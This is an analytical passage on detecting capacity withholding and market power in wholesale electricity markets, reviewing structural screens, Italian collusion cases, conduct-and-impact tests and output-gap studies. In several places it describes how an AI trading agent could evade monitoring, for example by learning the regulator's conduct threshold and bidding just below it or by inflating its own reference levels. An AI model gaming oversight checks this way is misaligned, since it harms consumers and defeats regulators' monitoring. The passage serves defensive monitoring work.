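Competition authorities often start from market shares, and FERC has long screened for concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Morris et al. (2023) give the example of four sellers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which produce an index of 3,000. For sellers A to D, the index is 3,136. When demand falls from 100 to 60, A's residual supply index rises from 0.70 to 1.17 and A is no longer pivotal, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays the same because it is calculated only from shares of capacity.

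A seller can be pivotal with a small share of supply. In California's peak hour of 2002, Sheffrin's figures put total supply at 49,474 megawatts and demand at 48,070. The largest supplier had 4,424 megawatts, all uncontracted. That was 9% of supply, well below the 20% share that regulators used as a warning sign, but its index was 0.94. Supply exceeded demand by only 1,404 megawatts, so any seller with more than about 3% of supply and no contracts was pivotal in that hour. An AI seller that withholds only in hours like this one will look harmless if judged by its average share over the year.

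Market share is just as misleading when a congested line keeps rivals out. Sheffrin notes that her index leaves out congestion within the area, and PJM deals with it by testing each transmission limit separately, which helps only once the operator has found the right limits. A seller can also help create the shortage that makes it pivotal. Zhang and Hobbs, who studied how to assess competition on individual grid paths, point out that local generators can cause congestion by withholding power, because more then has to come in over the same lines.

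### Results that depend on the inputs

Structural screens are less objective than they look, because somebody has to decide what counts as supply. CAISO estimated that its market was probably structurally uncompetitive in 55 hours of 2018. Its own market monitor had found significantly more such hours, mainly because it made different assumptions about supply and demand.

False outage reports can make honest sellers appear pivotal. Sheffrin subtracts outages from the capacity of fuel-burning plants. For all other plants, including hydro, she counts the larger of the energy offered and the energy produced. Suppose A falsely reports that 15 of its units are broken. Total supply falls to 115 and A's own capacity falls to 45, so A's index stays at 0.70. But B's index falls from 1.00 to 0.85, and C's and D's fall from 1.10 to 0.95, so these three honest sellers now appear pivotal. A reservoir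 or battery that neither offers nor produces energy would have the same effect, because Sheffrin's second rule would count its capacity as zero.

It is safer to compute the index twice, once with rated capacity and once with declared capacity. An investigator can use a large gap between the two results to identify which outages are worth checking, though the gap doesn't show that they are false.

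### When several sellers use one provider

Suppose B, C and D all buy their bidding program from the same company. None of them is pivotal alone, but counted as one seller they have 70 units and an index of 0.60, which is lower than A's. Whether to count them as one seller is both a legal and an economic question.

PJM's rules give a partial answer. They count corporate affiliates together, and they assign capacity to whoever controls it, "by contract or otherwise", even if someone else owns it. The wording leaves unclear whether software can have such control. The bidding programs in Eschenbaum's account of Australian batteries come close, but the owner can still override the program and keeps the profit, so one could argue that the owner never gave up control.

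The incentive to withhold depends on the program's objective. If it maximises each owner's profit separately, B's program gains from a higher price only on B's 30 units, so B's incentive to withhold is the same as before. If it maximises the revenue of all customers together, the three sellers have the incentive of a single seller with 70 units. A market operator usually cannot see the objective. It can still compute the index both by owner and by provider, but for the second it must require sellers to name the provider that decides each unit's offers.

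### Two Italian cases

A structural screen gives the same result for a pivotal seller that withholds and one that doesn't, so an investigator has to look at the offers to tell them apart. Markets differ in how soon they release this data. PJM publishes individual offers after about four months, while the Italian market operator regularly publishes each offer with its price, quantity, plant and seller. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) uses such published offers to test behavioural screens on two real cases. The cases involve decisions by power companies in 2010 and 2016, so they are evidence about withholding but not about AI sellers.

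Each case involves two markets. In the day-ahead market, plants can choose whether to take part, and every accepted seller receives the same price. Close to delivery, the grid operator Terna buys balancing services from plants that can react quickly. Those plants must take part, and Terna pays each one its own asking price. Such a plant can therefore stay out of the day-ahead market and still sell later, at a much higher price if Terna has no alternative nearby. Withheld capacity could then earn more than capacity sold normally, which makes withholding far more attractive than in the four-seller example, where the units A keeps back earn nothing.

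In Campania in 2010, three companies owned four power plants, which were the only ones running in their local area on Sundays and public holidays from May to October. The companies asked such high prices in the day-ahead market that none of the four plants sold there. They knew that Terna, the grid operator, would then have to start at least one of the plants through the balancing market, and they took turns supplying it. The average balancing price was two and a half times the day-ahead price. The market operator did not suspect a cartel, since balancing plants are normally more expensive. An anonymous tip led to an investigation, which found secret communications between the companies.

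In the Brindisi case of 2016, a company that owned three of the four relevant plants started withholding them from the day-ahead market on its own. The owner of the fourth plant later did the same. The withholding was most systematic from 21 April until the competition authority opened its investigation on 15 June, and Terna's balancing costs were 320 million euros higher than in the previous year. The authority found no explicit communication and treated each company's conduct individually. One company agreed to preventive measures. The authority did not consider the other's market position strong enough to hold it liable.

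Proz and Huber label the affected periods in both cases as collusive, so their classifier learns to recognise an agreement from one case and, from the other, what may have been two companies each withholding supply for its own benefit.

### The withholding screens

Proz and Huber propose four screens for the day-ahead market: the number of offers, the total quantity offered, the number of offers accepted and the total quantity accepted. They intend the first two to catch physical withholding and the last two to catch economic withholding. The four-seller example, with each block of capacity counted as one offer, is a useful test of whether they do.

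| Screen | Honest offers | A keeps back 15 units | A offers the 15 units at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offers | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Quantity offered | 130 | 115 | 130 |
| Offers accepted | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Quantity accepted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the quantity offered falls, and only under physical withholding. The number of offers stays at five because A only shrinks one block. The number of accepted offers rises because D's offer is now accepted. The accepted quantity cannot change because buyers take 100 units whatever the price. The screens are more likely to detect withholding in a single zone of a larger market, where power from outside can replace the missing output, so the zone's own accepted quantity falls. They also work better when sellers withdraw whole plants, though the signal can still be small. Proz and Huber calculate that if the four Campania plants had disappeared from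 the day-ahead market, the number of offers would have dropped by four from an average of 130.

The Brindisi results are a reason for caution about the last two screens, accepted offers and accepted quantity, which appear to have risen during the collusion when Proz and Huber expected them to fall. Proz and Huber compare collusive and competitive hours with the Mann–Whitney test, which takes every possible pair of one collusive and one competitive hour and counts how often the first value is larger. For the full Brindisi data, a count of about 30,000 means no difference. The count is about 12,400 for the number of offers and 15,600 for the quantity offered, but 38,400 for accepted offers and 45,800 for accepted quantity. Offers fell visibly during the collusion, so the low counts indicate lower values in the collusive hours, and the high counts indicate higher ones unless the order of the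 groups changed between tests. In Campania, all four screens moved in the same direction.

### The classifier

Proz and Huber combined the four new screens with twelve older ones from research on bid-rigging in other industries, such as road construction. The older screens describe the spread of prices in one tender, which here means the prices plants asked in the balancing market to start up in a given hour. They include the variance of the prices, how lopsided their distribution is, and several measures of the gap between the two lowest. The gap is meant to reveal collusion because a cartel's chosen loser has no reason to ask a price close to the winner's.

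A computer program then learns which combinations of screens go with collusion. Proz and Huber used an ensemble, a weighted average of five standard methods: random forests, bagged decision trees, lasso regression, support vector machines and logistic regression. The ensemble gives each tender a probability of collusion, and tenders above 50% are classified as collusive. Proz and Huber trained it on a random 75% of the tenders, tested it on the other 25%, and averaged the results of ten such splits.

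They did this first with the balancing offers of the suspected plants alone, then with those of every seller in the zone. In the second version, they computed the price screens for every possible group of three or four sellers, so that four colluders would show up among honest competitors. The table gives the share of tenders that the ensemble classified correctly.

| Balancing offers | Older price screens | New withholding screens | Both |
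|---|---|---|---|
| Campania, suspected plants only | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Brindisi, suspected plants only | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Both cases, suspected plants only | 86% | 81% | 89% |
| Campania, all sellers | 99.9% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Brindisi, all sellers | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Both cases, all sellers | 99% | 87% | 98% |

The new withholding screens help when the classifier has data on only the suspected plants. With the full data, the older price screens are almost perfect on their own, and the withholding screens add nothing.

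### How much the accuracy figures are worth

The gains in the upper half of the table rest on very few tenders. After removing repeated price patterns and balancing the two groups, Proz and Huber had 37 tenders for Campania and 136 for Brindisi, so each test used about ten tenders for Campania and 34 for Brindisi. Adding the new screens cut the average number of mistakes from 3.9 to 2.1 out of ten in Campania and from 3.5 to 1.5 out of 34 in Brindisi. Guessing would classify half the tenders correctly, so the 61% accuracy in Campania without the new screens is better than guessing by about one tender in ten. The ten repetitions reuse the same 37 tenders, and even if those were all independent, the standard error of the 79% accuracy with the new screens would be close to seven percentage points. None of the sixteen screens differs significantly between the two groups in the Campania dataset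 by the Mann–Whitney test.

The near-perfect scores in the lower half have a different weakness, because every competitive tender dates from after the collusion ended. In Brindisi, the collusive hours run from 21 April to 15 June and the competitive ones come later in the year. In Campania, the collusion lasted from May to October. Anything else that changed around those dates, such as demand, fuel prices or the plants under maintenance, would also separate the groups, and the classifier cannot distinguish those changes from the effects of collusion. In the full Campania data, the lopsidedness of the prices separates the 428 tenders into collusive and competitive with no overlap. The cartel could explain this suspiciously clean split, but one change in the sellers' standard start-up prices in the autumn would produce the same result. A seasonal change could also explain why accepted offers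 moved the wrong way in Brindisi.

The random splits make this worse. Sellers often change their offers little from one hour to the next, so the three o'clock tender may be in the training data and the four o'clock tender in the test data. Proz and Huber removed exact duplicates from the balancing data, but near-duplicates remain, and a classifier can score well by recognising which week a tender comes from. Training on one case and predicting the other would be a harder and more informative test. Their combined figures do not provide this test, because a random split of the pooled data puts tenders from both cases in both the training and test data. Including the spring and summer of a year without collusion would also help.

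Proz and Huber warn that overfitting is a concern because their sample is limited and includes only two cartel cases. Their results are decent evidence that offers differed between two known periods, but weak evidence that the same classifier would detect a third cartel. The evidence is weaker still for AI sellers, because retraining them can make a classifier outdated.

### Why most alerts can be false

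A monitor has to search a market in which most periods are honest, while Proz and Huber tested their classifier on data that was half collusive. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of collusive periods and correctly clears 95% of competitive ones, and suppose 1% of periods are collusive. Among 10,000 hours, a little over a year, 100 are collusive and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 competitive hours, which is 495. Of its 590 alerts, only 95 are right:

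$$P(\text{collusive} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%.$$

With equal numbers of collusive and competitive periods, 95% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. The 50% cutoff also has to change. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate for data that is half collusive, then in the real market a tender rated at 50% has a 1% chance of being collusive, and only a tender rated at 99% or higher has at least an even chance.

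Because collusive periods are so rare, catching more of them would hardly raise the share of alerts that are correct, but reducing false alarms would raise it a lot. If the classifier cleared 99.9% of competitive periods, about 91% of its alerts would be correct. However, a test set of 34 tenders is too small to confirm a false-alarm rate that low.

Structural screens are an easier way to raise the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the operator runs the classifier only in the tenth of hours when some seller is pivotal, and all the collusion happens in those hours. That leaves 900 competitive hours, and the classifier produces 45 false alarms and 95 correct alerts, so 68% of alerts are correct. Assuming that all the collusion happens in those hours is optimistic, because sellers like B and C can profit without being pivotal, and a strict structural filter would discard the hours when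 they do.

Waiting for several alerts in a row does less to rule out false alarms than it seems to. If an unusual but honest condition, such as a plant closed for maintenance, sets off the classifier at noon, it will probably do so again at one o'clock, so ten alerts in a day may be no stronger evidence than one.

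## Comparing offers with those of a competitive seller

To judge an unusual offer, an investigator has to estimate what a price-taker would have offered. This is easiest for a plant that burns fuel, because most of its marginal cost is the market price of the fuel multiplied by the amount needed for each unit of electricity, which engineers know roughly. US grid operators compare offers with such estimates before they clear the market, and economists have used similar estimates on old records to look for withholding that nobody stopped.

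### Conduct-and-impact tests

US operators use both structural tests, such as PJM's, and conduct-and-impact tests, which start from the offer itself. Both kinds of test need an estimate of each unit's marginal cost (*Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors*, 2023).

In a conduct-and-impact test, the operator keeps a reference level for each unit, an estimate of the unit's offer price under competition. The conduct test compares the actual offer with this level. If the offer exceeds it by more than a set threshold, the operator runs the impact test, which clears the market twice, once with the offer as submitted and once with the reference level in its place. If the two clearing prices differ by more than a second threshold, the operator replaces the offer with the reference level. A very high offer that doesn't move the price stays as it is.

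NYISO, which runs New York's grid and power market, sets the conduct threshold for energy offers at 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour above the reference level, whichever is lower. It exempts offers below $25. These figures apply outside the areas that NYISO classes as constrained, and inside those areas only while no line limit affects them. For a unit with a reference level of $r$, the highest asking price that passes, leaving the exemption aside, is

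$$\min(4r,\; r + 100).$$

This margin is wide. In the four-seller example, A's more expensive units cost 30, so A can ask up to 120 for them. A's offer of 15 of those units at 100 would pass, even though it raised the market price from 40 to 70 and doubled A's profit. An offer at 121 would fail the conduct test. The operator would then compare the market price of 70 with the 40 it would otherwise be and, if it considered a rise of 30 too large, reset the offer to 30. But A gains nothing by asking 121 instead of 100, because D sets the price either way.

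The margin is deliberately wide. A 2019 draft of the New York rules authorises intervention only against conduct beyond well-defined thresholds, so that NYISO does not interfere unnecessarily with competitive prices. If the reference level is too low, replacing an honest offer with it can force a seller to produce at a loss. This risk is a good reason to leave room for error when the operator intervenes automatically and has no time to ask the seller for an explanation.

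An AI seller that learns from profit, and sometimes has its offers replaced, can learn the threshold even if nobody gives it the tariff. Its offers would then tend to bunch just below the threshold, which an investigator can check by plotting each offer as a multiple of its reference level. If the operator calculates reference levels from a unit's own accepted offers, the seller could also raise those levels gradually, much as a household can inflate its baseline in the British flexibility scheme. The test cannot detect capacity that the seller never offers, because it needs an offer to examine.

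### Price-taking dispatch in Germany

An operator's test checks one offer at a time, and it has to be lenient because any single cost estimate may be wrong. Xu and colleagues instead looked for a pattern across many hours. They estimated when 40 German power units would have run as price-takers between 2019 and 2024, and tested whether units were missing more often when their owners stood to gain from a higher price.

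The 40 units burn lignite, hard coal or gas. Xu and colleagues left out plants that the authorities hold in reserve. They also left out plants that supply heat as well as electricity, because electricity prices alone do not explain when those run. For each remaining unit, a program calculated the most profitable running hours at actual market prices, given the costs of fuel, carbon permits and starting up, and the lowest level at which the plant can run steadily. It scheduled five weeks at a time, so it could keep a plant running through a few unprofitable hours to avoid paying for another start.

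Nobody outside the companies knows the exact costs, so Xu and colleagues ran the program 1,000 times for each unit, varying the plant's efficiency, the fuel it needs for a cold start and the local fuel price. They kept an hour only if at least 95% of the runs agreed on whether the unit should be on. In the hours they kept, the benchmark matched what the unit did 82.5% of the time. In 8.0% of those hours the unit was off when the benchmark had it on, and in 9.5% it was on when the benchmark had it off.

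The 8.0% is not an estimate of withholding, because a benchmark with ordinary errors would produce mismatches in both directions, and here the surplus hours outnumber the missing ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the surplus is also strategic, since a company gains from a lower price when it has sold too much forward.

#### The profit from withholding in each hour

To find out how much of the missing output was strategic, Xu and colleagues calculated what a company would have gained in each hour by withholding one more megawatt. This gain is the difference between the two sides of the profit condition:

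$$g = \delta\,(q - F) - (p - c).$$

They estimated $\delta$, the price rise per megawatt withheld, from the relation between the market price and residual load, which is demand minus renewable output. Fuel prices changed a lot over the six years, so they split them into 12 stretches with fairly stable fuel prices and fitted the relation separately in each. The exposed output $q - F$ is the company's actual output minus what it had presumably sold forward, and $p - c$ is the unit's margin.

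In the median unit-hour, withholding a megawatt would have lost 13 euros. The gain was below 32 euros in 99% of unit-hours, and the largest gain was 197 euros.

#### The regression

Xu and colleagues then used a logit regression, a standard method for relating the probability of an event to some other quantity. Let $P$ be the probability that a unit is off in an hour when the benchmark has it on. Their result is

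$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -1.166 + 0.0102\,g .$$

The fraction on the left is the odds. Each extra euro of gain multiplies the odds by $e^{0.0102}$, an increase of 1.0%. The abstract describes this as an increase of about 1% in the probability, but the increase applies to the odds. When the probability is 24%, one more euro raises it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The following cases come from the study and show how the parts combine.

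| Price rise per megawatt withheld (euros) | Company's exposed output (megawatts) | Unit's margin (euros) | Gain from withholding one megawatt (euros) | Predicted probability that the unit is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 800 | 100 | −94 | 11% |
| 0.008 | 800 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 800 | 1 | 31 | 30% |
| 0.04 | 4,900 | 1 | 195 | 70% |

In the case with a gain of 31 euros, withholding one megawatt raises the price by 0.04 euros on 800 megawatts, which is worth 32 euros, and gives up a margin of 1 euro. Putting 31 into the regression gives −1.166 + 0.316 = −0.850. The odds are therefore $e^{-0.850} = 0.43$, and the probability is 0.43/1.43, or 30%.

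In the study's most striking result, the probability rises from 24% to 71% as the gain rises from 0 to 200 euros. The calculation is right, but 200 euros is slightly more than the largest gain in the data. At a gain of 32 euros, which 99% of unit-hours fall below, the probability is only 30%. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues suggest that a 200-megawatt unit could reach 200 euros by gaining 1 euro on each megawatt. This is wrong because the coefficient applies to the gain per megawatt, and a gain of 1 euro per megawatt leaves the probability at 24%.

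The pseudo R-squared is 3.1%. It measures how much better the regression fits than a model that assigns every hour the same probability. Xu and colleagues expected a low value, since the measure would be close to zero in a perfectly competitive market. But such a low value means the regression cannot identify which missing hours were strategic. Even when withholding gains a company nothing, the model predicts that a unit will be off in 24% of the hours when it should be on.

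The association is positive in each of the six years, but the coefficient was 0.0408 in 2019 and only 0.0081 in 2022, at the height of the gas crisis. Xu and colleagues suspect that companies were more careful in 2022 because regulators were watching. The coefficient may also have been lower because energy prices were far higher that year, which made one euro smaller relative to the companies' costs and to the errors in estimating them. Assuming their model is correct, they estimate that withholding raised the hourly price by 4 euros per megawatt-hour on average, and by up to 160.

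#### The study's assumptions

Contract positions are confidential, so Xu and colleagues assumed that each company sells its average output forward every month, separately for peak and off-peak hours. This is reasonable on average. RWE, one of the largest German producers, told investors in 2020 that it had already hedged more than 90% of its output from fossil-fuel plants through 2023. But the method depends on hourly differences between output and contracts, which company reports don't include. When Xu and colleagues assumed no forward sales at all, the coefficient fell by about a third but stayed positive.

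The study leaves out all reported outages, so it misses any withholding hidden by false outage reports. It also misses partial withholding, because it records only whether a unit was on or off.

Xu and colleagues had no public data with which to correct for redispatch, in which a grid operator orders some plants to produce less and others more because a line is congested. Leaving it out could bias the results in either direction, since a plant that shuts down on such an order counts as missing and one that starts up counts as surplus. Xu and colleagues also left out income from balancing services, which can be an honest reason to keep a plant out of the main market.

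### The output gap in California

The long dispute about California's power crisis shows how much can depend on the choice of benchmark. In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices there were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 and 1999. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, tested whether costs and scarcity could explain the increase. Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy power at those prices, commissioned the research.

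They first estimated a competitive price for each month from the costs of the state's gas plants, actual demand and actual imports. The main uncertainty was the cost of nitrogen oxide emission permits, which plants around Los Angeles had to buy. For June, the estimated competitive price was between 65 and 75 dollars per megawatt-hour, depending on the assumed permit price, while the actual price averaged 120 dollars.

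High prices alone did not show that anyone had withheld output, so Joskow and Kahn looked for missing production. They picked the hours in which the price exceeded the running cost of nearly every gas plant, and left out hours when congestion kept southern power from reaching the north. In June 2000, 96 hours qualified. A price-taker would have run its plants at full capacity in those hours. Joskow and Kahn call the difference between capacity and production the output gap. Their averages for southern California were as follows.

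| Company | Capacity (megawatts) | Output | Output gap | Gap as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 1,232 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 1,342 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 1,298 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 42 | 6% |
| Total | 11,308 | 7,394 | 3,913 | 35% |

Some of the missing capacity was standing by as reserve. The grid operator held an average of 1,326 megawatts of unused reserves in the area during these hours. Joskow and Kahn assumed that these four companies supplied all of it, which favours the companies because dams and imports probably supplied some. Almost 2,600 megawatts, or about 23% of capacity, still remained unexplained, while similar plants had historically been out of service about 7.5% of the time. In northern California, reserves were larger than the gap, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion about withholding there.

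Breakdowns could explain part of the remaining gap. In their strictest check, Joskow and Kahn counted only units that were producing some power in the hour being studied, so a unit that was completely off could not add to the gap. The southern gap for June shrank to 1,770 megawatts, still 444 more than the unused reserves. The August gap shrank to 1,118 megawatts, slightly less than the reserves. The evidence is therefore strongest for June, when plants had also just come back from spring maintenance and should have been reliable.

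#### The objections

Scott Harvey and William Hogan disputed an earlier version of this analysis in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding* (2001) and continued the argument in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California* (2001). They objected mainly that a simple benchmark leaves out things real operators must consider, and that the resulting errors look like withholding.

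Start-up costs can make a competitive seller appear to under-supply. Suppose a 100-megawatt unit costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour to run and 5,000 dollars to start, and the price will be 60 dollars per megawatt-hour for three hours. Running the unit would earn 10 dollars on each of 300 megawatt-hours, or 3,000 dollars, which is less than the start-up cost, so a price-taker leaves it off. A benchmark that compares only the price with the running cost would count 100 megawatts as missing for three hours.

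Operators also have to decide hours ahead whether to start a slow-starting plant, so a bad demand forecast can leave it off when the price turns out high. A plant may be off because it has broken down, or because limits on annual emissions make it sensible to save its running hours for later in the year.

In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001), Joskow and Kahn accepted some of these points. They limited their analysis of missing output to June, when companies could not yet have known that they should save their running hours for an even more expensive August. They also recalculated their competitive prices. Their estimate for August fell from 122 to 81 dollars, and in their 2002 paper it was between 87 and 105. These estimates differed by as much as 41 dollars, but all of them were well below the actual price, so they still supported the conclusion that prices were too high.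 With a benchmark this uncertain, however, it would have been impossible to judge a seller asking 20 dollars more than its estimated cost.

Joskow and Kahn rejected the argument about start-up costs and forecasts, reasoning that if forecasting was so difficult, operators should also have started plants that then lost money. Hogan and Harvey had found one such case, a unit called Alamitos 2 on 17 June, and Joskow and Kahn found no other among some 660 cases in their June sample. This is a good argument, but the choice of hours weakens it. Joskow and Kahn studied hours in which the price turned out high, including those when demand was unexpectedly high. Operators that started a plant and lost money would show up mainly on days with low prices.

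Mansur (2007), in *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, measured how much it matters to leave start-up costs and similar constraints out of a competitive benchmark. He studied the PJM electricity market in the summer of 1999, just after many sellers there were allowed to offer above cost. Using a simple benchmark that ignored these constraints, he found that production cost 13% to 21% more than it would have under competition. He then built a second benchmark from sellers' behaviour in 1998, when they still had to offer at cost. He estimated how each unit's output had responded to prices and costs that summer, and used this to predict what it would have produced in 1999 under competition. With the constraints accounted for in this way, the excess fell to between 3% and 8%.

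The simple benchmark had therefore overstated the damage about threefold. These figures measure wasted production costs in another market, so they cannot be used directly to correct the Californian gap. Mansur's second benchmark still gave evidence of withholding, because the two companies that stood to gain from higher prices produced less than predicted and the others produced more. His method needs a period in which the same sellers were not free to withhold, so it cannot be used on a program that has traded freely since its first day.

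#### Outages and incentives

The historical outage rate of 7.5% may also be the wrong standard for a crisis. *A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant's Generating Plant Outages in California* (Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki, 2005) found that plants should break down more often when they run harder. It also found that Mirant's outage rates during the crisis were significantly below what the company's earlier record predicted. But Mirant's plants were in northern California, where Joskow and Kahn had not been able to establish withholding. Running plants harder would have had to triple the outage rate to explain the gap in southern California.

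Duke's output is the best evidence against that explanation. Its southern plants ran at 94% of capacity while a third to a half of its three competitors' capacity there was not producing. Duke had apparently sold 90% of its potential output forward, so it had little to gain from a higher price. Hogan and Harvey answered that AES had sold even more forward and still had unusually many outages. Joskow and Kahn replied that AES had in effect rented its plants to another company, Williams, which decided how much to produce and profited when prices rose. As with shared bidding programs, the incentive depends on who controls the offers and who receives the revenue.

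Joskow and Kahn conceded that all the outages might have been genuine and that they could not prove any particular unit was off for strategic reasons. They argued that the gap was large enough that the companies should have to prove the outages were genuine. Their evidence that much more output was missing than usual is strong, but their evidence about the reason is weaker because it depends largely on the contrast between Duke and three other companies.

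### What hourly incentives add

The German study partly answers Hogan and Harvey's objection, because it relies on the association between missing output and the gain from withholding, not on the amount of missing output. If the benchmark overlooks some cost, it reports too many missing hours. When those extra hours are spread evenly, they make the 8.0% too high but do not create the association. An error would bias the regression that way only if it were larger in the hours when withholding is profitable. Xu and colleagues also included start-up costs, which removes the most obvious source of error.

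Some errors, however, are correlated with the gain from withholding. That gain depends partly on the unit's margin, and when the margin is small, a small cost error can more easily make a profitable hour unprofitable. Suppose the benchmark puts a plant's margin at 1 euro but underestimates its cost by 3 euros. A price-taker would switch the plant off, and the study would record a missing unit in an hour when withholding looked attractive. With a margin of 100 euros, the same error would not affect the decision. In the study's examples, the probability that a unit is off rises from 11% to 25% when only the margin changes. Slightly underestimating the costs of plants that are not withholding could produce a similar rise.

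Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding hours in which their 1,000 runs disagreed, but that works only for errors within the range of costs they tried. The program also used the actual prices for all five weeks, while real operators had to forecast them, and forecasting mistakes matter most when margins are small.

If a unit is missing more often when its owner has more output exposed to the price but the unit's margin is unchanged, a cost error cannot so easily explain it. The study's examples predict such an increase, from 30% to 70%, but the prediction comes from a single coefficient for the combined gain, so it does not show that exposure matters separately. A regression with the margin and the benefit of a higher price as separate variables would be a better test. The study is decent evidence that German companies withheld more when doing so was profitable, but its estimate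 of how much is uncertain.

### When the cost is an opportunity cost

All these benchmarks begin with the price of fuel, but a battery's cost depends on a forecast of later prices. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) therefore describes strategic withholding by storage as extremely difficult to identify.

Rare price spikes make this comparison especially hard. Suppose tomorrow's price will be 1,000 if there is a shortage and 50 if there isn't, and ignore losses. The lowest price at which a price-taking owner should sell today depends on how likely it thinks a shortage is.

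| Believed chance of a shortage | Value of keeping one unit until tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 3% | 78.5 |
| 5% | 97.5 |
| 7% | 116.5 |

If today's price is 90, an owner who believes there is a 3% chance of a price spike should sell and one who believes there is a 5% chance should wait, and neither is withholding supply. To estimate the true chance to within two percentage points, an investigator would need about 475 days of data, assuming that each day is independent and nothing else changes. The second assumption is doubtful over such a period because of new power plants, new batteries and changing weather.

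The value of waiting also differs between units of charge in the same battery. Suppose an operator expects hourly prices of 50, 60, 80, 90, 70 and 55 for the evening. If the battery can deliver full power for only one hour, the operator should wait for 90. If it can do so for four hours, the operator would sell at 60, 80, 90 and 70, so they should ask no more than 60 to sell all the charge. Asking 90 in every hour would leave three-quarters of it unsold.

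#### California's default bids and proposed limits

CAISO accounts for opportunity costs in its default energy bid, the price it substitutes for an offer when it intervenes against market power. According to *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders*, storage bids under CAISO's manual should cover these costs and include "the highest (predicted) price, corresponding to the storage duration of the resource". *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (2025) lists the operator's 2023 final proposal for such a bid among its references.

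Under a rule like this, the operator and the seller argue about forecasts instead of costs. If the operator uses its own forecast, it may force a battery seller with a better forecast to sell too early, and that energy won't be available at the evening peak. If the operator accepts the seller's forecast, the seller can justify a high offer by predicting a high price. A single forecast also leaves out the rare price spikes that make up much of the value of waiting.

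Researchers have therefore proposed limits that allow for uncertainty. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds* calculates how far above its immediate cost a storage owner might bid under a price cap, even if it isn't trying to move the price. This depends on how often prices spike. The paper also finds that owners who allow for uncertainty in their offers can lower the cost of the whole system, if the uncertainty is of a suitable size. Some withholding is therefore useful, and too strict a limit would do harm.

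*Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* proposes that the system operator set a separate limit on storage bids at each location in the grid. The operator would choose the limits to minimise the system's cost under a chance constraint, which is a condition that must hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when inputs like renewable output are uncertain. In simulations on an eight-zone model of New England's grid, the limits reliably lowered the system's cost when batteries withheld a lot, and the benefit grew with the amount withheld and the amount of storage.

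The limits also raised the batteries' own profits, which suggests that the simulated batteries had been asking for more than was profitable, as an owner does by waiting too long for a price spike. Owners who withhold successfully should earn less when their offers are limited, so the simulations are better evidence about excessive caution than about market power. A limit on selling prices also doesn't help against an owner who withholds by storing less energy in the first place, as the single owner in Brock and colleagues' simulation did.

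Another way to obtain a benchmark is to infer a battery's costs from its past behaviour. *Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors* proposes this for the battery's wear costs, efficiency and capacity, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess. Any benchmark based on past behaviour would make a seller that has always withheld look normal. Here, a battery that has always withheld would look like one with high costs.

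#### Checking what waiting earned

An investigator can also check whether an owner was waiting honestly without knowing its forecasts, because the owner usually sells the energy later and the records include the price it got. A price-taker with sound forecasts waits only if it expects to do at least as well later, so across many evenings the later price, after losses, should average no less than the price it turned down. If an owner turned down 60 on a hundred evenings and then sold the same energy for 52 on average, either its forecasts were poor or it was gaining somewhere else, for example on the output of its other batteries.

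This check is slow when owners hold back energy for rare price spikes. If a shortage occurs on one day in twenty, an owner waiting for one has a 36% chance of seeing none in twenty days, and would appear to be withholding supply until one came. Pooling data from many batteries has limited benefit because a shortage usually affects all of them on the same day.

#### Computing capacity and labour

An hour of processor time that nobody buys is lost, so a provider with idle processors, unlike a seller of stored energy, cannot be saving those hours for a better price. It can still have an honest reason to turn work away, because accepting a long job now may prevent it from taking a better one tomorrow.

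Suppose a customer offers 2 dollars an hour for a processor for a whole week. If the provider waits a day, it loses 48 dollars. If a customer who pays 4 dollars an hour then takes the remaining six days, the provider earns 288 dollars more over those days than the cheaper job would have paid. Assuming the cheaper job is still available after a day, waiting is profitable on average when the chance of finding the higher-paying customer is above one in six. An investigator can't estimate that chance from the provider's electricity bill, but booking records can help, because they show how often higher-paying customers arrived after earlier periods of waiting. The provider may also have kept the processor free for its own work or for sudden demand from existing customers, and an investigator can compare those explanations with how the processor was later used.

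For labour, the missing number is the value of a person's time. A ride-hailing driver who logs off may be tired, have a family to look after or earn more on another platform, and no market price reflects these reasons. A program that schedules a fleet of cars has an incentive to create a shortage that an independent driver lacks, because the shortage raises the fares of the fleet's other cars. Independent drivers working in the same area at the same time can therefore serve as a rough benchmark, much as Duke did in California. If the fleet regularly takes cars off the road just before fares rise, and independent drivers do not, the difference needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as a shift change or a charging schedule that applies only to the fleet.

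## Monitoring offers that are revised within minutes

The comparisons so far assume each seller makes one offer per period. In many markets, a seller can revise its offer until just before the market clears, and an AI seller can do this hundreds of times a day. A monitor therefore has to keep every version of the offer. It also needs a rule for when a run of small gaps between offer and benchmark deserves attention.

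### What the record has to contain

Suppose seller A from the four-seller example uses a program, and offers for the interval from 18:00 to 18:05 are due at 18:00. This invented log shows every offer A made for that interval and its offer for the next one.

| Time submitted | Units offered | Declared capacity | Last tested capacity | Reason given | Operator and agent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
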